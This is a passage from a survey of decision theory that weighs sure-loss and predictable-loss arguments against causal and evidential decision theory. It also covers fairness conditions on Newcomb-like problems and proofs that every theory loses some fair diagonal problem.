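The LessWrong post *Dutch-Booking CDT*, later replaced by a revised argument, derives a sure loss without the Monday step. It uses the story in which Death has predicted which city the agent will be in. While she is choosing, she thinks that either city gives her a 50% chance of survival. An exploiter offers her a side bet that costs 1 unit of value and pays 3 if she survives, and she buys it because it seems to have an expected gain of 0.5. Once she has chosen, she is almost sure that Death has foreseen her choice, so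 she accepts 0.5 units from the exploiter in return for paying 3 if she survives. The two payments of 3 cancel out if she survives and neither is made if she dies, so she loses 0.5 units either way.

Foresight does not help her, because the exploiter offers the later deal whether or not she has accepted the side bet. Refusing the side bet would not stop her from accepting the later deal, so the side bet still looks worth taking when she chooses.

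### Causal theories that escape the sure loss

The buyer loses 20 cents because he cannot control on Monday what he will do on Tuesday, so one remedy is to let him choose for both days at once. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss *policy-CDT*, a version of CDT under which he does on Tuesday whatever CDT would have had him commit to on Monday. He has four policies: pay to opt out, buy the first box, buy the second, or refuse everything. Refusing everything leaves him 20 cents better off than opting out in every state, so he never pays on Monday.

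The follower of policy-CDT still buys a box on Tuesday. The prediction was already made on Monday, so the policy of buying the more promising box has a causal value of at least $0.50, and no other kind of policy is worth more than zero. He therefore loses an average of 25 cents, while a follower of ordinary CDT loses 20. Over a hundred such weeks, he would lose about $25 and the ordinary follower exactly $20. Policy-CDT passes a test that counts only sure losses, even though its follower loses more on average.

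Policy-CDT is also hard to state precisely. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If her policy is the one CDT would have recommended before her first decision, she should take one box on Saturday, because committing to that on Thursday could still have influenced the scan. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would come after the scan, and she should take both boxes. It seems odd that her choice in Newcomb's problem should depend on whether she had an unrelated decision to make before the scan. Or suppose the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, beliefs and decision theory, receives Monday's offer. Under ordinary CDT she pays the 20 cents, but Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unclear what policy-CDT should tell the couple.

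Another modification also removes the expected loss. The buyer may consider several sets of probabilities for the boxes rather than settle on one. These include one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is. If he judges each purchase by the set that makes it look worst, he buys neither box. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that pays $1,000 more on every set. Both kinds of loss therefore count against orthodox CDT, but not against every theory that recommends two-boxing.

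### Predictable losses charged to evidential decision theory

Defenders of CDT have looked for cases in which followers of EDT, rather than CDT, foreseeably lose. In *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, Arntzenius (2007) describes Mary, who must repeatedly bet on either the Yankees or the Red Sox when they play each other. The Yankees win 90% of the games.

| | Bet on the Yankees | Bet on the Red Sox |
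|---|---|---|
| Yankees win (90%) | +$1 | −$1 |
| Red Sox win (10%) | −$2 | +$2 |
| Average | +$0.70 | −$0.70 |

Before each bet, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win her bet. If he tells her that she will win, the Yankees bet will bring her $1 and the Red Sox bet $2. If he tells her that she will lose, the Yankees bet will cost her $2 and the Red Sox bet only $1. By EDT she should bet on the Red Sox either way, so she always does, and she loses an average of 70 cents a game. A follower of CDT holds fixed the probability that the Yankees will win, ignores the announcement, and gains an average of 70 cents. (Arntzenius assumes that this bettor has no opinion about which bet he will place. If he knew he would bet on the Yankees, the announcement would tell him who was going to win.)

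Mary's loss is predictable but not sure, since she wins $2 whenever the Red Sox win. She can predict it herself. Beforehand she would rather bet on the Yankees, and she would pay up to $1.40 not to hear the announcement, because without it she would gain $0.70 on average instead of losing $0.70.

Arntzenius traces the trouble to violations of a principle he calls Weak Desire Reflection. Roughly, the value an agent places on an option now should equal the value she expects to place on it after merely learning more. In support, he imagines a friend who shares your beliefs and aims, then learns something the friend may not tell you and advises you how to act. You should surely take the friend's advice, and your better-informed future self is such a friend. EDT violates the principle, while CDT satisfies it if the agent describes the possible causal situations in enough detail.

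He does not think this vindicates orthodox CDT, because its followers change their minds when they learn what they have decided. His example is Johnny, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Johnny thinks it 1% likely that he is a psychopath, but 90% likely given that he presses. He values his own death at −100 and the death of all the psychopaths, if he survives, at 10. While he is deciding, pressing is worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so he decides to press. Once he updates on that decision, pressing is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89. The buyer in Adversarial Offer changes their mind in the same way.

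Ahmed and Price (2011) reply to the baseball case on behalf of evidentialists in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*. They argue that the case is subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's work on when one can coherently believe in causes that act on the past. They also argue that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. The table shows why the population matters. People who bet on the Red Sox do better by $1 whether the predictor has announced a win or a loss, but they do worse overall because they hear the bad announcement nine times in ten, while people who bet on the Yankees hear it one time in ten.

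In Newcomb's problem the positions reverse. Two-boxers do better among people whose opaque box is full, and also among people whose opaque box is empty, but one-boxers do better overall. Each side sorts the cases before comparing winnings when that helps its theory. *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, a blog post on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes Ahmed as sorting cases by the evidence the agent has when she chooses. A result is foreseeable, in his sense, only if that evidence supports it, so Mary does not foreseeably do worse once she knows she will win. The reviewer, a two-boxer, replies that this amounts to judging theories by whether they agree with EDT. He would sort by every relevant fact outside the agent's control, and he admits he cannot justify this without begging the question himself.

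Wells tries to avoid the quarrel over sorting by letting a fair coin fix what everyone can win. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a box holds a $6,000 check if the coin landed heads and a $4,000 invoice if it landed tails. The agent must take the box, but may either take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Nobody has a reason to pay, until a predictor adds a light. He has forecast whether she will pay for the box, and he sets the light as follows:

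- If the box holds the check and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on.
- If the box holds the invoice and he expects her to pay for it, he turns the light off.
- Otherwise he tosses another coin to decide.

She may look at the light for nothing before she chooses, or pay $2,000 not to see it. Suppose she thinks the predictor is perfect. Once she has looked, the evidential values are these:

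| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | +$3,000 (certainly the check) | +$2,667 (check two-thirds likely) |
| Light off | −$3,667 (check one-third likely) | −$4,000 (certainly the invoice) |

According to EDT, she should pay for the box whatever the light shows. She knows this beforehand and knows that the first coin was fair, so she expects to average −$2,000 if she looks. If she instead pays the $2,000 fee, she will take the box for free and average −$1,000, so she pays it. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free because paying cannot change its contents, and averages +$1,000. Wells shows that the result also holds for a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

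An agent who follows EDT would do as well as one who follows CDT if she could commit in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells replies that the CDT agent cannot commit in advance either, so this inability cannot explain why the EDT agent ends up poorer.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has presented a decision problem in which his main claim holds. He finds four possible problems in the example and argues that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each. He also claims to have a different case in which the two groups have equal opportunities and CDT's followers end up poorer. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that the comparison is not between like cases, because the agents have different evidence at the first stage: one knows that she will later follow EDT, and the other knows that she will later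 follow CDT. He adds that a follower of CDT who expected to follow EDT at the second stage would pay the $2,000 too.

Weatherson answers that Ahmed's objection would also rule out comparing one-boxers with two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, since they too have different beliefs about the opaque box, and Ahmed thinks that comparison favours EDT. The objection would also rule out using Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out against CDT. The buyer in that case pays on Monday because he expects to follow CDT on Tuesday, and a follower of EDT with the same expectation would pay too. So if the objection answers Wells's argument against EDT, it also answers the sure-loss argument against CDT.

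### Arguing from guaranteed sums

In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer argues against CDT without comparing average winnings. A decision *guarantees* a sum if the agent knows that some particular option would yield it, and *forces* a sum if she knows that every option would. His Guaranteed Principle is that a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees a sum to one that forces a smaller sum. The reasoning is that extra options never make a decision worse for someone who will choose well among them. The principle does not apply to people who expect to choose badly. For example, a man with a lesion that makes him pick the worst option available has good reason to want fewer options.

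Spencer applies the principle to the Frustrater, the case with a $40 envelope and two boxes that hold $100 between them. An agent must enter one of two rooms. In Room 1 she receives $35. In Room 2 she faces the Frustrater and can guarantee herself $40 by taking the envelope, so the principle favours Room 2. But a follower of CDT knows that she would take a box in Room 2 and that the Frustrater would probably have put the money in the other one. If she thinks his predictions are almost perfect, she expects almost nothing from Room 2, so she takes the $35.

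The principle mentions only known sums, but the premise that a follower of CDT prefers Room 1 needs a probability. If she is sure that the Frustrater expected her to take a box, and he picks the right one with probability *r*, she expects 100(1 − *r*) dollars from Room 2. She prefers Room 1 only if *r* is above 65%. Her $5 sacrifice therefore comes from a predictable loss, like the buyer's 20 cents. Spencer agrees that her choice of room is reasonable, given what she would do in Room 2, but he thinks her mistake is the disposition to take a box there. He also notes that one-boxers might reject the Guaranteed Principle because it resembles the causal dominance reasoning that favours two-boxing, though he expects CDT's defenders to accept it.

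### Whether earlier and later selves may disagree

Defenders of CDT can say that a person's earlier and later selves often have good reason to disagree. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines her, a follower of CDT would pay to bind herself to one-boxing, but if she hasn't bound herself, she later takes both boxes. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. She can easily defend it, because the commitment would have influenced what the predictor put in the box, while her later choice cannot.

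Spencer thinks this defence sometimes excuses even a sure loss. In a case he adapts from Ahmed, a transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $50 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and a $50 debt if the predictor expected her to take both. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. She can bet that it was right, staking $75 to win $25, or that it was wrong, staking $25 to win $75.

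| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet he was right | +$75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet he was wrong | +$25 | +$25 |
| Both boxes, bet he was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet he was wrong | +$135 | −$65 |

She knows in advance that once she has chosen her boxes, any sensible theory will tell her to bet that the predictor was right. If she thinks that the $50 and the debt are equally likely, CDT assigns −$25 to one-boxing and then making that bet, and −$15 to two-boxing and then making it. So she takes both boxes and is certain to lose $15, though another sequence of choices would have guaranteed her a gain of $25.

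Spencer sees nothing irrational here. The two selves are like the players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by not cooperating and both end up worse off. Taking both boxes is better by $10 by the first self's probabilities, however the second self bets. Betting on the predictor is better by $30 by the second self's probabilities, which now take account of the first choice, whatever the first self did. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, from the same series of blog posts on Ahmed's book, defends CDT in a similar case. It argues that an agent controls only her present choice, so she should treat her later choices like those of another person. What she does should therefore not be judged against a sequence of choices that she cannot now bring about.

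Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that an event separates the two points of view in Newcomb's problem, but not in Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out. The seller makes the prediction on Sunday, so the buyer loses no causal influence over the boxes between Monday and Tuesday. He also learns nothing about them in that time. His view changes only because CDT treats the choice he is making now differently from his past and future choices.

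Spencer's point that the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma fails for his two rooms also applies to this buyer. Suppose the buyer is certain that the seller expected him to buy a box, and thinks each box is equally likely to be the one the seller expected. His Monday self and his Tuesday self then both assign a causal value of $0.50 to turning down Monday's offer and buying a box, and −$0.20 to paying on Monday. They agree that the first sequence is better, yet the Monday self pays to prevent it.

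A defender can still answer that the choice the buyer controls changes overnight. The reviewer accepts that CDT's recommendation can depend on whether an agent controls two choices together or one after the other, even if nothing else changes between them. This explains why the buyer pays on Monday, but not why he should buy a box on Tuesday, which is what his critics object to. Oesterheld and Conitzer urge caution about cases with several decisions, and they point out that anyone who ignores such cases must still answer the Adversarial Offer, which involves only one choice.

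EDT does better by their test, because something does happen between its followers' conflicting judgments: a letter arrives, a predictor makes an announcement, or a light comes into view. But Wells's light costs nothing to look at and doesn't affect what is in the box. Wells sees paying $2,000 to avoid seeing it as a violation of a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, by which it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if doing so costs almost nothing. Seeing the light explains why the agent's preference changed, but it doesn't show that she was right to pay.

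### Why evidential losses are not sure

Someone who follows EDT cannot suffer a sure loss relative to a fixed sum in a finite series of offers that she can refuse for free. This assumes that she updates her beliefs in the standard way, knows that she will keep following EDT, and keeps her memory. At the last offer, refusing leaves her with what she had, so she accepts only if people in her position who accept do at least as well on average. Refusing the offer before that therefore has an expected value of at least zero, and so does whatever she chooses instead. The same reasoning applies to every earlier offer. If her average result is at least zero by her own probabilities, she cannot also believe that she will lose in every state. This argument fails for CDT because the value it assigns to an act can differ from the average result of people who perform it, by 75 cents or more in Adversarial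 Offer.

Wells's problem shows the limits of this protection. Eva, who follows EDT, pays $2,000, although looking at the light and then taking the box for free would have left her exactly $2,000 richer in every state. But her total still depends on the coin. Suppose someone removes this risk before she sees the light, with a fair bet that pays her $5,000 on tails and costs her $5,000 on heads. Taking the box for free now brings her $1,000 for certain, and paying for it costs her $2,000 for certain. Seeing the light no longer gives her any relevant information, so she looks at it and takes the box for free. An exploiter who tried to make Eva's loss certain would therefore remove her reason for paying. Conitzer's Dutch book against some followers of EDT needs a different kind of case, based on a puzzle in which the agent loses her memory.

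The same standard is harsh on updateless theories. When the coin lands tails, a follower of UDT gives Omega $100. This is a sure loss against a fixed sum if we count only the states she still thinks possible when Omega asks, but not if we count those she thought possible before the toss. To decide which states to count, we would first have to settle whether a rational agent judges her acts by her present information or by an earlier policy, which is the main point on which UDT and its rivals disagree.

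The sure-loss test separates CDT from EDT, but not by how much their followers lose. The buyer who foresees his mistake fails it by losing 20 cents, while the follower of policy-CDT who loses 25 cents passes. Eva's $2,000 doesn't count because a coin also affects her total. If critics count predictable losses too, Eva's fee and Mary's 70 cents count alongside the buyer's 25. But then they must say which onlooker's forecast matters, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about that for the same reasons that they choose different boxes.

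## Counting only predictors that respond to behaviour

Sorting losses by how certain they are does not answer a simpler complaint, that some predictors punish people for the theory they follow rather than for what they do. One such predictor pays followers of alphabetical decision theory and punishes everyone else. Good reasoners end up poor, but hardly anyone holds this against them, because they would be punished whatever they chose. A critic might therefore agree to count only problems in which the predictor responds to what people do.

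### Decisions and the procedures behind them

Yudkowsky (2010) proposed a restriction of this kind in *Timeless Decision Theory*, which introduced timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT. He wanted to criticize theories whose followers would wish to follow a different theory. CDT has this defect in Newcomb's problem, because its followers would commit to one-boxing if they knew about the problem in advance. But he saw that almost any theory has the defect in some situation.

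In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a superintelligence offers the parent of a three-year-old two boxes. Box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. The parent must pick whichever box comes first in the alphabet, *because* it comes first, or the superintelligence will kill the child. It can read the parent's thoughts, so taking box A in order to save the child does not count. A parent who could edit her own mind would make herself choose alphabetically this once. Yudkowsky would think less of any theory that told her not to, but he does not conclude that alphabetical order is a good way to choose.

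So he looked for conditions under which doing badly reflects on the agent. She should do worse than others in the long run, not just because of one piece of bad luck, and she should foresee this. These conditions are not enough. Suppose a gene gives people a taste for chewing gum and makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, while gum protects against abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die of an abscess. Among non-carriers, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers do. A carrier who chews gum does far worse than a non-carrier who abstains, and she knows this, but chewing was the right choice for her.

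Yudkowsky therefore added a condition that he called decision-determination: everyone who makes the same decision gets the same payoff, whatever procedure led to the decision. He pointed out that nearly all the problems in the literature meet this condition, because a payoff table with one row for each act does not record how the agent chose the act. In such a problem, a clever agent can get the same payoff as anyone else by making the same decision. If alphabetizers do well only because the first option in the alphabet happens to pay most, an agent who knows this can take that option too.

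In symbols, let *a* and *b* be the acts of two agents, and let P(*a*) and P(*b*) be the outcomes they get in problem P. The problem is fair, or extensional, if

*a* = *b* implies P(*a*) = P(*b*).

### What counts as behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares adopted this idea when they presented FDT. They concede that no theory does best in every situation, but claim that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT wherever the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". The first requirement excludes the dishonest mugger, who can rob a follower of UDT only by lying about the coin. The second depends on what "behaviour" covers. It might mean the agent's act, or her whole policy, including what she would do in circumstances that never arise, or even what she would do in other problems.

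In counterfactual mugging, two people can act alike and receive different sums. When the coin lands heads, nobody has to do anything, but Omega rewards only those who would have paid him on tails. The problem is therefore fair only if we count policies as behaviour.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz separates policies from acts in other problems with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque one, and may take the opaque box or both. A demon has tried to find out what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem. The opaque box is empty if the demon concluded that she would take one box there, and holds a million if it concluded that she would take both. Nobody has a reason to leave the $1,000 behind, so everyone takes both boxes. People who would two-box in Newcomb's problem get $1,001,000, and people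 who would one-box there get $1,000.

| Problem | What the predictor responds to | Fair if "behaviour" covers |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Whether she will take one box | Her act in this problem |
| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | What she would do on seeing both boxes full | Her whole policy in this problem |
| Counterfactual mugging | What she would do if the coin landed tails | Her whole policy in this problem |
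| Newcomb's Revenge | What she would do in Newcomb's problem | Her acts in other problems too |
| A predictor who gives nothing to followers of TDT | Which theory she follows | Nothing would make it fair |

Yudkowsky and Soares need to count policies as behaviour, since they use transparent boxes and blackmail to show that FDT does better than its rivals. They do not count acts in other problems. For example, they set aside a mind reader who gives a million to anyone she expects to two-box in Newcomb's problem, a case very close to Newcomb's Revenge.

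If we also counted behaviour in other problems, the restriction would exclude almost nothing. A predictor who wanted to reward the followers of one theory over another could ask what each person would do in a problem where the two theories give different advice, without asking which theory she follows. He could identify alphabetizers, for instance, by checking whether a person would take the alphabetically first option in a hundred unrelated choices.

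Schwarz still sees no difference in fairness between Newcomb's problem and his own case, the Revenge. The demon favours people disposed to one-box in Newcomb's problem and people disposed to two-box in the Revenge. To reply that only Newcomb's problem concerns the choice at hand, we must know where one problem ends and the next begins. Suppose an agent knows that a demon will toss a coin to decide which of the two games she plays. What she would do in Newcomb's problem is then part of her policy for a single, larger problem, so the larger problem is fair by the standard that counts the transparent-box problem as fair. No one does better in it than a follower of UDT, because she considers both halves when she chooses her policy. She does worse than two-boxers only if we look at the Revenge on its own, or if she gave too little weight to the chance of meeting it.

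### Whether Newcomb's problem is fair

Many causal decision theorists would count Newcomb's problem itself as unfair. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave CDT one of its first formal statements, wrote in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

In reply, Yudkowsky describes a predictor who really does hate the followers of a theory Q. At 7 a.m. he inspects a woman named Quenya and leaves her opaque box empty because she follows Q. Everyone in this game takes both boxes, including Quenya, since leaving the $1,000 behind would gain nothing. Her poverty has nothing to do with her decision. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, would fill the box for Quenya, a follower of CDT or an alphabetizer, as long as he expected them to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares add that having no say in which decision procedure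 you embody is different from having no say in what you do. They also think that explaining FDT's winnings as a reward for irrationality begs the question, because whether one-boxing is irrational is the point in dispute. That explanation does work for alphabetical decision theory, which gives bad advice nearly everywhere else.

Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that requiring the outcome to "depend only on the agent's behaviour" is not a neutral standard. If the dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it is the kind that causal decision theorists care about, Newcomb's problem is not fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. He can vaguely see a reading on which FDT's followers do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

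The symbolic condition avoids the word "depends" but does not answer his complaint. It requires that agents who act alike, such as one-boxers, all get the same payoff, whereas causal decision theorists object to comparing agents who act differently. Joyce's Rachel could not have got a million by leaving the transparent box, and the condition does not concern what she could have got. A problem can therefore be extensional even if some people in it have much better options than others.

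*Poor one-boxers*, another post on the blog where Schwarz published both pieces, describes a case in which two-boxers end up richer. A pensioner cares only about how much money he can spend today. Each morning he receives $1,000 if he took two boxes the day before, and $100 if he took one. A psychologist whose predictions are about 99% accurate then offers him a small Newcomb's problem, with $10 in the transparent box and either $100 or nothing in the opaque one. By the time he chooses, he already has his pension. If he follows EDT, he takes one box and has $200 to spend on most days. If he follows CDT, he takes both and has $1,010. The post says it would still be unfair for two-boxers to ridicule one-boxers for not being rich, because two-boxers choose both boxes for the extra $10, and the large pension is a side effect that arrives on a day they don't care about. It argues that one-boxers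 have no better right to boast about the million in the standard Newcomb's problem.

This case is a bigger problem for EDT than for FDT. A follower of FDT who chooses a policy would take both boxes, because the same procedure determined yesterday's choice and therefore her pension. The case is also not a fair problem if we look at one day alone, since part of that day's money depends on what the pensioner did the day before.

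Schwarz separates the question of how well a theory's followers fare from the question of whether they choose rightly, and decision theorists have long accepted that being irrational can leave someone better off. He gives the example of Donald, who has committed an indiscretion that Stormy might use to blackmail him. If Donald refuses to pay, she will expose him and both will suffer. If she knew that he would refuse whatever the consequences, she would leave him alone. Donald would be better off being that kind of person, but once he faces the demand, he is better off paying.

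Which theory does better in this case depends on whom we compare. Among people who already face a blackmailer, those who pay do much better. If we include the people whom blackmailers leave alone, those who would refuse may do better. Schwarz agrees that the wider comparison makes sense, but thinks it addresses an engineer's question about which rule would make an agent do well over its lifetime. To judge a theory of choice, he would rather compare results over a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better on that test, but admits he cannot prove that it is the right test.

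### Fair problems that TDT loses

Even if we accept the restriction and agree that Newcomb's problem passes, TDT still loses to its rivals in some fair problems. In 2012 an online critic described two problems in which the payoff depends only on which boxes the player takes, and in which TDT's followers do worse than everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares later thought that some theory might never lose to a rival in a fair problem, and reported that they had been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

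One is a variation on Newcomb's problem. Omega says that before the player arrived, he simulated a follower of TDT facing this same problem. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if it took both. The transparent box holds $1,000 as usual. A follower of TDT reasons that the simulated agent decides as she does, so the opaque box would be empty if she took both. She takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A follower of CDT or EDT can conclude by the same reasoning that the simulated agent took one box, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. The critic noted that if Omega raised the sum in the transparent box to almost a million, followers of CDT and EDT would win nearly twice as much as the follower of TDT.

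The other problem has ten boxes, of which the player may take one. Omega ran many simulations of a follower of TDT and put $1,000,000 in the box she was least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered one if several tied. The least likely box cannot have more than a 10% chance of being taken, so a TDT follower can do no better than choose at random with equal chances. This puts the money in box 1 and gives her a 10% chance of finding it. Anyone who follows another theory can work this out and take box 1. With a thousand boxes, the TDT follower's chance would be one in a thousand and the others' would still be 100%.

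Both are diagonal problems, like Skalse's construction with a transparent and an opaque box. Omega never checks which theory the actual player follows. A follower of TDT who somehow took both boxes in the first game would receive $1,001,000, like anyone else.

A player might try to avoid losing by noticing a small difference between herself and the simulated agent. Suppose Omega simulated Alice, an artificial agent, and the player is Bob, whose program differs only in a comment containing his name. Bob can reason that Alice will take one box and that, since he is not Alice, he can safely take both. But Omega can simulate Bob's program next time. And if Bob concludes from trivial differences that his decisions and Alice's are unconnected, he may also defect against her in a prisoner's dilemma. TDT was meant to let near-copies cooperate in that case, so Bob would need a rule for when a trivial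 difference matters.

Another response is that the simulation singles out TDT, even though Omega does not check who is playing. A third version of the game removes this objection. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads he simulates a follower of CDT in this problem, and on tails a follower of TDT. He fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. The two theories now have exactly the same chance of being the one he simulates. The average winnings depend on what each theory recommends:

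| | The other theory recommends one box | The other theory recommends both |
|---|---|---|
| My theory recommends one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| My theory recommends both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because its followers would always get $1,000 if it recommended taking both. CDT recommends taking both, since the contents are already in place. The opaque box is full half the time for followers of both theories, so CDT's followers average $501,000 and TDT's average $500,000.

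TDT has again lost to a rival in a fair problem, but the table makes it hard to say that CDT gave the better advice. CDT's followers finish $1,000 ahead of TDT's only because TDT's caution fills the box for both groups. If CDT recommended one box, its followers would average $1,000,000, which is $499,000 more than they get now. A theory's followers can therefore finish ahead of a rival's and still do worse than they would if their own theory gave different advice.

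Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this difficulty in a footnote, where they imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts as Fiona, their follower of FDT, would. Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the game as intuitively unfair to her, although its outcome depends only on the player's act. They suggest comparing her result with that of a CDT follower in a game that punishes anyone who acts as he would. But they admit having no principled way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another, or to tell whether a match always exists.

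### The proof for every theory

In 2014, researchers who worked on updateless theories proved that this trouble is general. They used provability logic, a formal system for reasoning about what the axioms of arithmetic can prove. In their model, a decision theory is a rule that takes a description of a problem and returns an act, and a problem is a rule that takes an act and returns an outcome. Each must refer to the other, but if each ran the other's program, the calculation would never end. The problem may therefore run the theory's program, while the theory may only check what the axioms prove about the problem. A standard theorem then guarantees that pairing any theory with any problem yields exactly one act and one outcome.

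Take any theory T and any situation with at least two acts and two outcomes. The proof builds a fair problem that T loses:

1. Write a rule that compares two acts. It returns the best outcome if they differ and the second-best if they are the same.
2. Put T's own act in both places and treat the result as a problem for T. By the theorem, T recommends exactly one act here. Call it B.
3. Make a new problem by keeping B in one place and leaving the other open for whoever is playing. A player gets the second-best outcome if she does B and the best outcome if she does anything else.
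4. Check what T recommends in the new problem. When its follower plays, T's act again stands in both places, which is the situation that produced B. So T recommends B.

T's followers therefore get the second-best outcome, while followers of a theory that recommends some other act get the best one. The problem is fair because a player's act matters only through its comparison with B, and B is the same for every player. The logic can prove that the problem is fair. So no theory of this kind, including a version of UDT, does best in every fair problem.

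Once we know what B is, the problem reduces to a trivial table. If B is "press the left button", then the left button brings the second-best outcome and the right button brings the best. Anyone who saw this table would press the right button. T fails because the problem does not give the table directly, and deriving it would require working out T's recommendation before T has made it.

### Rivals that reason longer

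The same researchers proved a second theorem that is more favourable to UDT. Their model of UDT goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the available acts in turn for a proof from the axioms that taking the act would bring about that outcome. It takes the first act for which it finds such a proof, or a default act if it finds none.

In any fair problem, each act has a definite outcome, even if it is hard to work out. If we add these outcomes to UDT's axioms as a finite list of true statements, UDT can prove that the best act brings the best achievable outcome. It will not stop too early at another act, because it would first have to prove that the act brings an even better outcome. It would then take that act and, because its axioms are true, get that outcome, which is impossible. So for every problem that the logic can prove to be fair, some finite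 set of true added axioms lets UDT do as well as any agent can.

This does not produce a best theory, because different problems may need different additions. UDT with any particular addition is itself a theory, so the construction above yields a fair problem on which it loses.

The second theorem does support a common reply to diagonal problems, that rivals win only by reasoning longer. In Omega's game with one simulation, a follower of CDT must work out what a follower of TDT would do and then take a further step. We would expect someone who thinks for eleven years to beat someone who thinks for ten. If we told the one who thought for ten years what the other had discovered, she would do equally well. On this view, the rival knows more, but her way of choosing need not be wiser.

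The reply fits some diagonal problems better than others. A follower who leaves the $2,000 behind in Skalse's problem may know it is there, so she does not lack the information, at least in the ordinary sense.

Better reasoners do not always win either. In a puzzle called Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor in Newcomb's problem has less computing power than the agent, so she can work through his reasoning and learn his forecast before she chooses. Suppose she follows a version of UDT that acts on whatever it can prove. Once she has proved whether the opaque box is full or empty, she can also prove that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so she takes both. The predictor cannot follow her calculation in detail, but he can foresee the result, so he leaves the box empty. A simpler agent who takes one box without investigating gets the million.

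It is unclear whether this puzzle is fair. As in Newcomb's problem, the predictor cares only about which boxes the agent will take. But his accuracy depends on how complicated her reasoning is. If he cannot trace a long calculation, he may predict that she will two-box when she would one-box. She would then receive less than an agent whose simpler reasoning he predicts correctly, even though both take the same box.

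Strictly, a game with a predictor who makes mistakes, including the usual one who is right 99% of the time, is also not extensional, because some one-boxers find nothing. We can relax the condition to require only that people who act alike have the same *chances* of each outcome, but that works only if the predictor is equally accurate about everyone. Suppose he recognizes 99% of the one-boxers who reason carefully and 60% of those who act on a whim. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 on average to careful reasoners and $600,000 to impulsive ones, so the payoff depends on how people reach their decisions. Human predictors' accuracy presumably varies in this way to some degree, so even the relaxed condition holds exactly only for idealized predictors.

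### When two agents face the same problem

Comparing two agents in a diagonal problem makes sense only if they face the same problem, and Skalse gives three standards for this. Two situations are *physically equivalent* if they have the same possible states, the same acts with the same consequences, and the same value for each outcome. They are *experientially equivalent* if the agents make the same observations before choosing, and *epistemically equivalent* if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition. Agents in physically equivalent situations usually make the same observations and so have the same beliefs, but not always.

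If followers of different theories face Skalse's own problem and know which theory they follow, their situations are physically and experientially equivalent but not epistemically equivalent. The difference is clearer in the simulated version of Newcomb's problem, where a follower of CDT knows that Omega did not simulate her, while a follower of TDT cannot rule out having been simulated. If only epistemically equivalent situations count as the same problem, TDT's followers did not do worse than anyone else on their problem, because no one else faced it.

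This answer creates a problem for one-boxers. Suppose a follower of EDT and a follower of CDT each know their own theory and face the original Newcomb's problem. The EDT follower expects to take one box and concludes that the opaque box is probably full, while the CDT follower expects to take both and concludes that it is probably empty. Because their beliefs differ, they are not facing the same problem by the epistemic standard, so the one-boxer's winnings are no evidence against the two-boxer. The comparison would stand only if neither could predict her own choice. Skalse notes that some people will find this result undesirable, but it is welcome to causal decision theorists because it gives them Joyce's conclusion by a different argument. FDT's defenders can hardly use the epistemic standard to excuse their losses in diagonal problems and then drop it when they count their winnings in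 Newcomb's problem.

Skalse considers another response, that the theory gives the right advice in its own diagonal problem because any other advice might leave its followers with nothing. But then the rival's follower, who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000, presumably chose rightly too. The right choice would then depend on which theory a person follows, and Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying the two followers face different problems.

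### What the restriction does to the charges against each theory

If critics count only fair problems, they have to give up the problem that penalizes everyone except alphabetizers, the demon who hates followers of Q, and the mugger who lies. We learned little from these anyway. The diagonal problems remain, so every theory still loses to some rival in some fair problem.

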